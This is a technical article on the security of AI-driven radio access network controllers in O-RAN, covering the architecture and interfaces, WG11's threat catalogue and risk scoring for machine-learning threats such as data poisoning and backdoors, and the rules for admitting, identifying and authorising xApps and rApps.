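# Security of AI-driven radio access network controllers

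## How AI-driven controllers run a mobile radio network

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio to the core network, which keeps subscribers' accounts and carries their traffic to the internet. The RAN consists of base stations and their software. Each base station serves one or more cells, the areas its antennas cover. Many times a second, the RAN decides which phone may send, on which frequencies and through which cell.

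Software inside the base station has always done most of this work. Operators are starting to move part of it to a RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a separate software platform for applications that monitor and control the RAN. Third parties write many of these applications, and many rely on machine-learning models. One application on a RIC can read measurements from many base stations and change how they behave, so the controllers need their own security rules.

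*Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (Liang and Zhang, 2026) describes a traditional RAN as one in which a single vendor supplies tightly coupled hardware and software with proprietary interfaces. The operator depends on that vendor for upgrades and security, but an attacker has fewer ways in. O-RAN, the RAN architecture with open interfaces, lets operators combine products from several companies. Each open interface also gives an attacker one more place to try. Liang and Zhang note that O-RAN improves security in one way, since an operator can patch a single component without overhauling the whole system.

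The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded in 2018, specifies the open architecture, and its Work Group 11 (WG11) writes the security specifications. 3GPP, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, specifies 4G and 5G, including the base station, which O-RAN splits into separate components. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, republishes O-RAN ALLIANCE documents as its own specifications. These editions can be out of date, so readers may need to check the version. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1 of a WG11 text that had reached version 14.0 by February 2026. The GSMA, the operators' trade association, runs a security assurance scheme for network equipment, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE set up a programme under that scheme for O-RAN products in 2025.

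### The parts and the interfaces between them

O-RAN adopts and extends 3GPP's division of a base station into three units, according to *Understanding O-RAN* (2022). The radio unit, usually at the antenna, transmits and receives the signal. The distributed unit schedules spectrum and time for each phone, in a loop that can take less than 10 milliseconds. The central unit has a control part, which manages connections and moves phones between cells, and a user part, which carries subscribers' data.

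Two controllers manage the base station. The near-real-time RIC runs control loops of about 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and its applications are called xApps. The non-real-time RIC, part of a larger management system called Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), handles anything slower than 1 second. Its applications, called rApps, typically work over minutes to hours (Sbeglia Nin, 2025, *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform*). It also supports model training and sends policies to the near-real-time RIC. A cloud platform, the O-Cloud, can host the near-real-time RIC and the central and distributed units on ordinary servers, while the radio unit remains a physical box.

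The architecture description that ETSI (2026) published defines what connects these parts.

| Interface | Connects | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Near-real-time RIC and the central and distributed units | Measurements upward; control commands and policies downward |
| A1 | Non-real-time and near-real-time RIC | Policies, extra information for xApps, model management |
| R1 | rApps and their platform | Data, service discovery, authorisation, AI workflow services |
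| Y1 | Near-real-time RIC and outside users of its analytics | Analytics about the state of the RAN |
| O1 | SMO and the near-real-time RIC, central and distributed units | Fault reports, configuration, performance data |
| O2 | SMO and the O-Cloud | Management of servers and of the software on them |
| Open Fronthaul | Distributed unit and radio unit | Radio data, timing, control and management |

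The near-real-time RIC uses the E2 interface to apply a model's output to the radio network. Through E2, it may monitor a function in the base station, override it, or set a policy for it. Each central or distributed unit connects to only one near-real-time RIC, but one RIC can serve many units, so anyone who takes over a RIC gains influence over all the units it serves. ETSI requires the units to keep providing service if the RIC fails, perhaps with poorer optimisation, but this requirement does not protect subscribers from a RIC that keeps running and sends bad commands.

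A1 policies take precedence over the standing configuration, and a policy can apply to a single phone. They are temporary and disappear when the near-real-time RIC restarts, and the specification classes them as not critical to traffic.

ETSI adds that, for any given task, the slow loop has to take significantly longer than the fast one, or the system may not settle. The two loops are easiest to follow in traffic steering, the task of choosing which cell should serve each phone.

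### Steering a phone to a better cell

A phone near the edge of its cell measures the strength and quality of the signals around it and reports them to the base station. The central and distributed units send these measurements over E2 to the near-real-time RIC, along with data about how busy each cell is. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens next in the O-RAN reference implementation, which divides the work among four xApps.

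1. A monitoring xApp turns the incoming data into metrics for each phone and each cell, such as received signal power, signal-to-noise ratio and the share of radio resources in use. It stores them in the RIC, where other xApps can read them.
2. An anomaly-detection xApp runs every 10 milliseconds. It reads the metrics, picks out phones whose users are probably getting unusual service, and sends the list to the traffic-steering xApp.
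3. The traffic-steering xApp calls a prediction xApp, whose model estimates the quality of service that each listed phone would get in a given cell.
4. The traffic-steering xApp weighs the predictions against an A1 policy, which can include the threshold for moving a phone, and decides whether to reallocate it. If the answer is yes, the RIC sends a command over E2 and the base station hands the phone over to the new cell.

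This all happens too fast for a person to take part. Each xApp relies on the output of the one before it, so a false reading from the phone can carry through to the handover decision without any xApp malfunctioning.

The example was only partly implemented in Cherry, the release that Habler and colleagues examined, which did not yet include the prediction xApp or the SMO's share of the logic. Cherry did include the anomaly detector, a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) that rated each signal as excellent, good, average or poor. A simple rule then picked out the anomalous phones. The detector's training data came from a simulator, and experts had set the thresholds for the labels. Results from this setup show how the software reacts to given inputs, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the same reactions would occur on a busy commercial network.

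### Training, deploying and retraining the model

The slower loop supplies the models in those xApps. The base station's units send performance data to the SMO over O1, and the SMO makes data available to rApps and to its own services, one of which manages the AI workflow. Habler and colleagues break that workflow into parts.

A data lake stores the raw measurements. A data host extracts the data an application needs, validates it and prepares a dataset. A feature store keeps computed model inputs so that several applications can use them. The training host fits the model to the data and checks its performance before deployment. The model goes into a catalogue with a record of the inputs it uses. A serving host runs the model from the catalogue on live data and monitors it. The application acts on the model's predictions.

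Radio conditions and traffic change, so a model that once predicted well may predict badly months later, and the operator retrains it on data from the running network. The model has influenced some of that data. For example, a phone that it moved to a different cell now reports from that cell. The repository also keeps the model's earlier classifications for later training, so a wrong entry can become a training example.

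These parts do not have to be in the same place. Habler and colleagues set out five layouts, which differ by the kind of learning and by how quickly the application must respond. Both RICs can train and run models, the central and distributed units can only run them, and the radio unit can do neither. In one common arrangement, the non-real-time RIC trains the model and the near-real-time RIC runs it. The data lake and the training host may also be outside O-RAN, which moves the most sensitive steps to systems that the O-RAN architecture does not describe.

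### Who owns which part

ETSI calls the developer of an application the "solution provider" and the operator that deploys it in its network the "service provider". Real deployments involve more companies. In July 2025, AT&T put an independent vendor's rApp into its live network, using an SMO platform supplied by Ericsson. Servers and container software, which keeps applications apart on a shared machine, may come from other firms.

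Who owns the model is the least settled question. *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 50 large operators by the consultancy Analysys Mason in January 2026. One Western European operator said it leaves development to rApp partners or the platform provider wherever it can, while a North American one was pushing to write its own rApps. Of the operators surveyed, 72% expected to license rApps mainly by subscription, which the consultants favour because the supplier can keep the AI models up to date. These updates also mean that an operator may, within a few months, be running a different model from the one it tested on admission.

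With so many companies involved, it can be unclear who answers for a given risk. *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability* attributes part of this problem to testing. Vendors may assess their products under different security frameworks, which can leave some risks that none of the frameworks cover. The paper proposes a chart that records who is responsible and who is accountable for each risk, as a starting point for discussions among the companies.

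### AI inside the base station

Much of the AI in mobile networks runs outside the RIC. Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and other established vendors are building machine learning into their own central and distributed units, in line with 3GPP's long-term plan for an AI-based radio interface in 6G, according to SNS Telecom & IT's *RAN Automation, SON, RIC, xApps & rApps in the 5G Era*. These functions can run in control loops shorter than 10 milliseconds, which are too fast for an xApp. Liang and Zhang point out that the vendor typically locks them into its own hardware, where the operator can hardly intervene. On a RIC, the operator can choose the model, replace it, or use another company's.

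Different security rules apply to AI in an O-RAN controller and AI built into other network equipment. O-RAN requirements for xApps, rApps and the RIC platforms do not cover a model that a vendor has sealed inside a distributed unit. ETSI also leaves out the interfaces that 3GPP maintains, including the links between the central and distributed units and the radio link to the phone. Trade reports often call both kinds of AI "AI-RAN", so an announcement of AI in a radio network may not involve an O-RAN controller.

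### What operators run in 2026

The controllers' slow loop is in commercial use. AT&T and Ericsson said the July 2025 rApp, which works over the standard R1 interface, was the first from a third party on any live production network. In July 2026 the British operator VodafoneThree put an SMO from the software company P.I. Works at the centre of its network overhaul, according to RCR Wireless News' *VodafoneThree puts P.I. Works’ SMO at the center of network transformation* (2026). Total Telecom's *Open RAN automation*, which draws on a 2024 forecast, describes Swisscom as deploying an SMO with a non-real-time RIC and Deutsche Telekom as planning its own SMO.

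Some of this already runs without supervision. An engineering lead at a large North American operator told van der Lande and colleagues that rApps there adjust parameters around the clock. When a site fails, the system tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to cover the gap, and engineers don't intervene. Most operators are less advanced. In the survey, 58% placed themselves at Level 2 (partial autonomy) on a scale up to Level 5, and 14% at Level 3. They expected the share at Level 3 to reach 53% within two years, and 94% planned to have AI agents coordinating several rApps by then. Ericsson, which sells an SMO platform, commissioned the study, and plans of this kind tend to slip, so the current figures are safer to use than the forecasts.

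In RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (2026), the market research firm SNS Telecom & Research expects spending on SMO and RIC platforms and their applications to grow by 40% a year through 2030.

There is less evidence that operators use the near-real-time loop. AT&T's rApp, the platforms at VodafoneThree and Swisscom, and the automation in the Analysys Mason survey all belong to the slower, non-real-time loop. The traffic-steering xApps described above come from a reference implementation.

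AI features in the RAN more broadly are past the laboratory stage. AT&T and Verizon have reported better throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage from them (Tomás, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*, 2026). In Australia, Optus reported live-network gains with Ericsson in September 2026, in predicting and compensating for coverage gaps and in link adaptation, which matches the data rate to radio conditions (Blackman, *AI-RAN gets real*, 2026). SK Telecom cautioned in the same report that spreading such functions across equipment from several vendors remains hard.

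Nokia's AI-RAN platform was still at the trial stage that month. According to Blackman's *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* (2026), Orange was preparing to test it in a live network and aimed to use the same computers for other AI work.

### Who could attack

The damage an attacker can do to a model depends on what they can read and change. Habler and colleagues work this out for each participant in an O-RAN network. They allow for inside parties that mean no harm, since criminals or a state may get in through an honest company's product, as happened with the SolarWinds management software.

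An attacker who is only a phone user has the least access but does not have to break into anything. By changing how the phone behaves, the attacker can change the measurements that the network collects. The attacker sees only the result, such as which cell now serves the phone.

An attacker who compromises a base station is in a stronger position and can falsify the raw measurements from every phone the station serves before they reach either RIC. If the operator runs a model in the central or distributed unit, the attacker can also access that model.

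A malicious or compromised app starts inside the controller. Habler and colleagues assume that its developer fully controls the app's own container but has no control over other apps. The platform still gives every app functions for reading telemetry, exchanging messages, and reading or writing shared storage. In the traffic-steering example, the monitoring xApp stores its metrics in the RIC for other apps to use, so an app with permission to overwrite them could feed the others false data without changing their code.

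An insider at the operator or a contractor already has legitimate access. An engineer who maintains the training host may have access to the dataset, the labels and the model's settings. Someone who manages policies could change the threshold for moving phones between cells without changing the model.

Suppliers can gain the widest access. Habler and colleagues assume that whoever provides the hardware or the container software can compromise anything that runs on it. A company that delivers training data or a finished model may know and control the whole training process, and it can complete an attack before the operator receives the file.

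## How O-RAN specifications identify and rate threats

Each team in WG11 models the threats to its part of the network, assesses the risk and uses the result to choose controls, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE. If a team overlooks an AI risk or rates it too low, WG11 is less likely to write a rule requiring vendors to address it.

### The four WG11 documents

The work is spread over four documents, all of which WG11 updated three times in 2024, as the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) reported in its yearly security update:

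- The threat model lists what needs protecting and what could go wrong, and rates each risk.
- The requirements and controls document contains the rules. A requirement states what a product must protect, and a control states the technical means.
- The protocols document explains how products must use standard security protocols.
- The test document describes how to check that a product does what the other documents demand.

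For example, an attacker who could change policies sent over the A1 interface to the near-real-time RIC could influence every xApp that follows them. WG11 therefore requires products to protect the integrity of A1 traffic, and the control is TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. The protocols document makes support for TLS 1.3 mandatory, and a tester can check whether a product has it.

The threat model itself is not binding. WG11 reclassified it from a technical specification to a technical report because it contains no normative requirements, which are those a product must meet to conform. It does include 17 "security principles", such as access control and secure storage, but these only describe what a system should do. If WG11 rates a threat High but never writes a requirement for it, vendors and operators don't have to address it.

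The O-RAN ALLIANCE added most of the AI threats during 2024, and version 5 of its *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) describes them in full. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) is version 3, which has about one page on machine learning.

### Listing what needs protection

WG11 follows ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information-security risk, and starts by listing the assets. Version 5 has 40 entries for data and more than 60 for components and interfaces. For each one, WG11 marks whether it needs protection in storage, in transit or both, and which properties matter: confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity, or protection against replay, in which an attacker records and resends a genuine message.

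The AI assets include training and test data with their labels, untrained models, trained models, the models' predictions, and the behaviour of the whole machine-learning system. WG11 marks training data and untrained models as needing protection both in storage and in transit, but trained models only in storage. This looks like an oversight, because trained models are also transferred, for instance from one RIC to the other, and WG11 identifies weaknesses in model transfer as a route to theft and tampering elsewhere in the same document.

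The O-RAN ALLIANCE distinguishes six types of attacker: cyber-criminals, insiders, hacktivists, cyber-terrorists, nation-states and "script kiddies", who have little skill of their own. It also assumes that administrators, integrators and operators are trustworthy and well trained. That assumption is hard to reconcile with including insiders on the list. It is also hard to reconcile with zero trust, which WG11 says it follows and which grants no user, device or application trust based on its place in the network. The O-RAN ALLIANCE itself reported that successful attacks on telecom companies by insiders working for nation-states increased in 2024.

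### Sorting threats with STRIDE

WG11 then sorts the threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme named for the initials of its six classes. Each class covers attacks on one security property.

| Class | Meaning | Property damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A user or program poses as another | Authenticity |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | A user or program denies a genuine action or command | Non-repudiation |
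| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they have no right to see | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | An attack keeps legitimate users from a service | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | A user gains rights that nobody granted them | Authorisation |

The AI threats fall into only three of these classes. Of the 37 in version 5, WG11 classifies 24 as tampering, 17 as information disclosure and 3 as denial of service. Seven of the threats are in two classes.

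STRIDE fits ordinary software better than it fits machine-learning models. A phone user can mislead a model through the phone's behaviour, and the resulting measurements may reach the RIC from a genuine base station over a properly encrypted connection. WG11 classes both this attack and an intruder's edit to the model's file as tampering. Access control would stop the intruder but not the phone user, so an engineer can't choose a defence from the STRIDE class alone.

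### Turning a threat into a score

WG11 rates severity and likelihood as Low, Medium or High, gives these levels the values 1, 2 and 3, and multiplies them:

risk = severity × likelihood

A product of 1 or 2 is a Low risk, 3 or 4 is Medium, and 6 or 9 is High.

Severity depends mainly on the damage. For integrity, Low means a barely noticeable effect, Medium means a change to some functions, and High means a complete change in normal operation. For availability, ratings range from a brief interruption to one lasting days or weeks. Severity is also higher if O-RAN has no requirement that addresses the threat.

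Likelihood depends partly on the access an attacker needs. An attack from the internet scores High, one that needs direct access to the target scores Medium, and one that needs administrator rights scores Low. Likelihood also depends on the number of exposed interfaces, how well the open-source or off-the-shelf software involved is maintained, and whether requirements exist.

Zero trust means assuming that an attacker may already be inside the network, so the O-RAN ALLIANCE says that likelihood should be at least Medium. The likelihood of spying can be High, because skilled intruders tend to move quietly and avoid damage that would reveal them.

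Once a threat has a score, there are four options: reduce the risk with a control, stop the activity that causes it, share the risk with another company (through insurance, for instance), or accept it. O-RAN requirements come from the first option.

### The AI threats in version 5

WG11 started from two general catalogues rather than from attacks on radio networks. The O-RAN ALLIANCE says its AI team used the 2023 list of top ten machine-learning risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and a 2021 report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Ten of the 12 threat families in version 5 match the OWASP list one for one. The other two are evasion, and energy and latency attacks.

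All the identifiers below begin with T-AIML, and the last column gives WG11's risk score.

| Family | Identifiers | What the attacker does | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | IM-1 to IM-4 | Alters training data, labels or live inputs, or questions the model to extract confidential data | Medium |
| Data poisoning | DP-01 to DP-03 | Feeds altered data into training so that the model learns wrong behaviour | High |
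| Membership inference | MEI-01 to MEI-03 | Works out whether a person's or group's data was in the training set | High |
| Model stealing | ME-01 to ME-03 | Copies a model to profit from it, to get at personal data in it or to prepare another attack | Medium |
| Model inversion | MOI-01, MOI-02 | Reconstructs training data from the model's outputs (MOI-01) or its internals (MOI-02) | High for MOI-01, Medium for MOI-02 |
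| Supply chain | SC-01 to SC-06 | Corrupts datasets, models, AI hardware, maintenance interfaces or software libraries | High for datasets (SC-01), Medium for the rest |
| Output integrity | OI-01, OI-02 | Changes a model's output to disrupt service or to treat some subscribers differently | High |
| Model poisoning | MP-01 to MP-04 | Changes a model's parameters, its code or its learning algorithm, or plants a trigger | Medium for the trigger (MP-04), High for the rest |
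| Model skewing | MS-01, MS-02 | Biases a model through its training data or through feedback in operation | High |
| Transfer learning | TL-01 to TL-04 | Attacks a model that developers will adapt for a new task | High for poisoned data (TL-01), Medium for the rest |
| Energy and latency | EL-01 to EL-03 | Learns about a model or its data from power use and timing, or overloads it with costly inputs | Medium |
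| Evasion | EV-01 | Alters a model's input during operation so that it gives a wrong output | High |

Some entries within a family are variants of the same attack. The data-poisoning entries cover one attack carried out with no, partial or full knowledge of the algorithm. An attacker with full knowledge can poison the data slowly, which makes the change very hard to detect. The membership-inference entries classify one attack in three ways: by what the attacker knows, by the mathematical technique and by whether the target is a person or a group.

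WG11 lists backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, under three families: supply chain (SC-03), transfer learning (TL-04) and model poisoning (MP-04). MP-04 also covers federated learning, in which several sites train copies of a model and share only their updates, so a single dishonest site can send a harmful update.

The output-integrity threats are among the few that WG11 wrote for mobile networks. In OI-01, a manipulated model produces wrong or out-of-range values, and the part of the network that uses them degrades or fails. In OI-02, the values are plausible but give one or more subscribers unfairly bad or good service. WG11 gives traffic steering as an example of where this could happen. An operator might notice a failed cell quickly but could easily mistake slightly worse service for a few customers for normal variation.

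The total number of AI threats is slightly unclear. The O-RAN ALLIANCE says that its 2024 analysis added 39 threats, but version 5, which it cites, lists 37 under the AI prefix. The section on the SMO contains three more AI threats, which bring the total to 40. In T-SMO-11, an insider poisons training data or models stored in the SMO. In T-SMO-12, an attacker reads or changes AI data or models in transit to or from outside systems, and in T-SMO-31, an attacker corrupts AI data at an external source. WG11 may have merged or dropped entries while drafting, but it has published no explanation. Readers can check the figure of 37 against version 5.

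### One threat from start to finish

T-AIML-DP-01, black-box data poisoning, illustrates the process. The attacker controls a data source and uses it to feed false examples into training. The attacker needs to know only the model's inputs and outputs. In the traffic-steering system described earlier, the source could be a compromised base station that reports false signal measurements.

1. WG11 identifies the assets. They include the training data, the trained model, the database that holds measurements from base stations, the applications that use machine learning, and the software of both RICs. Training data in storage needs confidentiality, integrity, availability and authenticity.
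2. It describes the threat and classes it as tampering, which damages integrity. It names all six kinds of attacker, and gives the vulnerabilities as weaknesses in the data sources and in the training database.
3. It matches the threat to ten of the 17 security principles, including authentication, access control, secure updates and monitoring.
4. It rates severity as High, because poisoned data would cause a major change in how the model works.
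5. It rates likelihood as Medium, with the comment that the attack "needs sophistication to execute".
6. It multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 6, a High risk.
7. It writes requirements. By early 2025, the O-RAN requirements for AI included the prevention of data poisoning.

Step 3 is the weakest. The ten principles don't include secure storage or trusted communication, even though the attack targets stored data that arrives over a network. WG11 does apply secure storage to IM-1, nearly the same threat. More importantly, none of the 17 principles is about checking whether training data is true. The compromised base station could have a valid certificate, an encrypted connection and permission to send measurements, and still send false ones. The robustness principle covers hardware, software and radio channels, and WG11 applies it to none of the AI threats.

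### How WG11 rated the AI threats

WG11 gave 17 of the 37 AI threats a High risk score and the other 20 a Medium one. It rated all 37 High in severity, so the scores differ only because it rated likelihood Medium for the first group and Low for the second.

WG11 rated the likelihood of 35 of the threats by how much skill an attack takes, choosing Medium where it "needs sophistication" and Low where it "needs high sophistication". It doesn't explain how it distinguished the two levels of sophistication. The factor it cites is where an attack has to start, which is scaled by access rather than skill. For the two exceptions, both output-integrity threats, WG11 rated likelihood by how far existing requirements protected against them, and noted that it had not yet specified any security for training data, trained models or predictions.

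The 20 Low likelihood ratings also break WG11's zero-trust rule that likelihood should be at least Medium. Under that rule, each of these threats would have scored 6 instead of 3, and all 37 threats would be rated High. Those ratings would be little help in deciding what to fix first. Still, the Medium scores for backdoors, stolen models and false labels are lower than the method allows, so they don't justify delaying work on those threats.

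WG11 gives some nearly identical threats different risk scores. Inserting or modifying training samples is Medium as IM-1, but DP-01 and MS-01 describe much the same attack and are both High. Changing labels is Medium as IM-3, but MS-01 also covers it and is rated High. Altering live inputs is Medium as IM-2 and High as EV-01. WG11 is also inconsistent about attacks that require full knowledge of the model. It treats this requirement as lowering the likelihood of model inversion but not of data poisoning.

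WG11 seems to have put some of its reasons for severity ratings in the wrong rows. It justifies the severity of MP-04, which damages integrity, by citing the disclosure of valuable information. For IM-4, which leaks information, it cites a major change in how the AI works.

Overlap in the threat model extends beyond AI. The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Open RAN Security Report* lists duplicate threats from WG11's analysis in an appendix. In a list of more than 160 threats, duplicates inflate the count and can lead two engineers to prioritize the same attack differently. The report also treats AI poisoning as an open challenge.

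According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, the threat model had reached version 8.0 by February 2026, and WG11 planned to update its initial risk analysis that year to account for newer requirements. Scores may well fall as a result, since the method lowers both severity and likelihood once a requirement exists. WG11 states that such likelihood ratings hold only if the controls are in place. A lower score in a later version would therefore be of little use in judging the risk to a controller whose vendor or operator has not implemented them. WG11 also studies new parts of the network separately. In July 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) listed a first study of assets, threats and possible solutions for D2, a newer interface of the distributed unit.

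### What a general catalogue leaves out

By starting from OWASP and ENISA, WG11 quickly covered all but a few of the well-known attacks on machine learning, but it also brought in material that has little to do with a RAN. TL-03 includes the risk of misclassification in self-driving cars and healthcare. EL-03 mentions battery drain, which is a concern for a phone or a sensor but hardly for a RIC on a server. The risk table's example of harm from evasion is an AI system that lets in unauthorised users, although xApps and rApps mostly monitor and tune the radio network.

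WG11 gives vulnerabilities less attention than attacks. It names no vulnerability in 26 of the 37 entries. A summary table later in the document fills the gaps, mostly with stock phrases such as "vulnerabilities in data sources". WG11 uses that phrase even for EL-01, in which an attacker works out a model's structure from its power use and timing. The weakness there is more likely shared hardware or poor isolation, so a developer can't learn from the entry what to fix.

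The summary table also lists every type of attacker for every AI threat. These include script kiddies, whom WG11 defines as lacking technical expertise, even for attacks rated as needing high sophistication. WG11 leaves script kiddies out of the physical and radio threats, so it could have left them out here too.

Responsibility is another gap. WG11 describes the duties of operators, equipment vendors, cloud providers, integrators, testers and administrators in some detail, down to who installs patches, but it gives none of them the job of checking training data, approving a model or retraining it. *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability* examines WG11's threats alongside FiGHT, a 5G threat framework from the research organisation MITRE, and identifies those that unclear responsibility makes most worse. Poisoned training data could easily be one of them, since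 the data may come from the operator, pass through a platform supplier and be used in a third party's rApp.

Habler and colleagues began their 2022 threat analysis with O-RAN's own applications, layouts and participants. The journal version, *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation* (2025), also demonstrates an attack on a traffic-steering model, proposes countermeasures, and provides a method and software tool for rating the risk that such attacks pose to one particular application.

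WG11 gives data poisoning one likelihood score for the whole of O-RAN. That score can't reflect how much more an engineer at the training host can change than a phone user can, or whether the training takes place outside O-RAN.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE notes that severity varies strongly with the use case and the deployment, and tells operators who want a full risk analysis to do one for each use case in their own network. A method like the one from Habler and colleagues could serve that purpose, but the operator would have to repeat the analysis for each application, and probably again when a supplier changes the model or moves its training elsewhere. WG11's list avoids this repetition and leads to requirements that apply to every vendor. An operator could use the list as a checklist and work out its own scores, starting with the applications that can change the network without a person's approval.

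## Admitting apps and limiting their access

Before an xApp can steer phones, the operator has to admit its software, give the running copy an identity, and decide which base stations and data it may use. WG11 has detailed rules for each step. The requirement numbers below are from ETSI's version 9.1 and may differ in later versions.

### From the supplier to the operator's catalogue

ETSI applies the same package rules to xApps and rApps, and these rules rely on digital signatures. A supplier signs a file with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the supplier's certificate can check that the holder of that key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The certificate states who owns the key and is signed by an authority the operator trusts.

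In the steps below, numbers that start with PKG have the full prefix REQ-SEC-ALM.

1. The supplier certifies the package (PKG-1), for example after vulnerability scans and penetration tests. It then signs the package and each file inside it (PKG-2 and PKG-4).
2. The SMO checks these signatures on arrival (PKG-5 and PKG-6). It uses a root certificate that reached the operator earlier through a separate trusted channel (PKG-14), so an attacker can't simply send a fake package with a fake certificate.
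3. The operator tests the package for known vulnerabilities and reports any it finds to the supplier, which must fix them (PKG-7a to PKG-7c).
4. The operator adds its own signature (SEC-CTL-ALM-PKG-1) and binds the package to its own network (PKG-8). The package then goes into the operator's catalogue.
5. When the operator starts the app, the O-Cloud checks both signatures and looks for unauthorised changes (REQ-SEC-OCLOUD-PKG-1 and PKG-2).

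Updates go through the same checks (REQ-SEC-ALM-SU-1), but protection against downgrades is weaker. An old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature from its supplier. ETSI requires the O-Cloud's own software to resist a return to such a version, but only recommends this for apps (SU-3). The operator must keep vulnerable packages out of the catalogue (PKG-12), which helps if someone removes old versions promptly.

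The O-RAN ALLIANCE also requires every delivery to include a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components. An operator can use this list to check quickly whether an app contains a library with a newly discovered flaw.

### Giving a running xApp an identity

A signed package is only a file. Once it runs, the near-real-time RIC needs a way to recognise it. The SMO first gives the new xApp the RIC's address, the RIC's root certificate and an initial credential. In ETSI's example the credential is an OAuth 2.0 token, a digital pass that gives its holder access to particular services. Registration then follows SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-12:

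1. The xApp opens a TLS connection and checks the RIC's certificate. It has no certificate of its own yet, so the RIC can't check the xApp in the same way.
2. The xApp creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and sends the RIC a request for a certificate along with the initial credential.
3. The RIC validates the credential, creates an identifier for the xApp and confirms that the xApp holds the private key.
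4. The RIC passes the request to the operator's certificate authority, which issues a certificate with the identifier inside it.
5. The RIC sends the xApp its identifier and certificate, and can include instructions for authenticating to each service.

From then on, the xApp and the platform use mutual TLS, in which each side checks the other's certificate (REQ-SEC-NEAR-RT-3). One xApp can't pose as another just by putting a different identifier in its messages, because it would also need the other xApp's private key.

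Someone who stole the initial credential before the xApp used it might be able to register a different program. In this procedure the RIC doesn't recheck the package signatures, relying on the O-Cloud to have checked them. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) reports that WG11 had earlier proposed a second check at registration, including whether the certificates had been revoked.

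The identifier is a random number for one running copy of the xApp (SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-13). It doesn't contain the developer's name or the version. To trace a series of bad handovers to a supplier, an engineer therefore needs a separate record that links each identifier to a package.

### Limiting what an xApp can reach

An xApp needs authorisation as well as an identity. REQ-SEC-NEAR-RT-4 requires the RIC to authorise each xApp's use of platform services in line with the operator's policies. For ordinary request-and-response services, the xApp obtains an OAuth 2.0 token and presents it with its request (SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-3). The platform can also prevent an xApp from discovering some services.

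Two kinds of E2 request matter most:

- **Subscriptions** ask a base station to report measurements or events. The operator can limit an xApp to some of the base stations that the RIC serves.
- **Control requests** change what a base station does. Only authorised xApps may send them, and only within a set scope, such as a list of base stations or one function of the RAN.

For example, an operator could let a traffic-steering xApp subscribe to and control only the base stations in one town. An attacker who took over the xApp could then disrupt handovers there but not in the rest of the region.

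ETSI is less clear about how the platform should enforce these limits. It treats E2-related services as time-critical and protects them with IPsec instead of TLS. IPsec encrypts and authenticates network traffic, but ETSI's summary of controls lists no authorisation method for these services, although it lists OAuth for the ordinary ones. Each RIC vendor has to choose a method, so two vendors may enforce the same policy differently.

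The shared database needs similar limits, since xApps exchange measurements and predictions through it. Its interface is the Shared Data Layer. The RIC must authenticate an xApp when it registers with this layer (REQ-SEC-NEAR-RT-1) and must authorise its access (REQ-SEC-NEAR-RT-2). Neither rule specifies how narrow that access should be. In the traffic-steering example, the monitoring xApp has to write metrics, but the anomaly detector only has to read them.

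*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) considers unneeded write access a credible risk, despite the authentication rules, unless operators regularly audit their policies and enforce them in detail. The attack in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) relies on a malicious xApp that can read and write the whole shared database.

### The parallel rules for rApps

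An rApp connects to its platform through the R1 interface, which must support encryption, integrity and replay protection (REQ-SEC-R1-1), as well as mutual authentication and authorisation (REQ-SEC-R1-2). TLS, mutual TLS and OAuth 2.0 provide these protections. The platform authorises the rApp's requests (REQ-SEC-NonRTRIC-2). It must also authenticate and authorise both ends of a data stream that uses Kafka, a message-streaming system (REQ-SEC-NonRTRIC-7 and -8).

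rApp identifiers must be unique and random (REQ-SEC-NonRTRIC-9 and -10). ETSI doesn't require the rApp's certificate to contain its identifier, as it does for xApps. It also contradicts itself on encryption. SEC-CTL-NonRTRIC-3 makes TLS on R1 optional for the platform, while SEC-CTL-R1-1 makes it mandatory. An operator buying a platform would do well to ask for the mandatory version in the contract.

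*Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) argues that R1 permissions are too coarse. A benign rApp may receive more data than it needs, and an attacker who later compromises the rApp could access that data. The paper also cites an experiment in which a malicious rApp used the platform's message broker to eavesdrop on performance data without being detected.

PKG-2 makes package signing mandatory, and ETSI explicitly applies it to rApps, so Riggio's article is wrong to report that O-RAN specifications don't require signing. Riggio's related complaint, that no rule sets how deeply an operator must examine an rApp before admitting it, is sounder, because PKG-7a requires only a test for known vulnerabilities.

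### What the interface protections prove

The table combines the O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 overview with ETSI's requirements. NACM is a set of rules that gives each group of users its own access rights to network configuration.

| Interface | Encryption and integrity | Authentication | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, R1, O2, Y1 | TLS | Mutual TLS | OAuth 2.0 |
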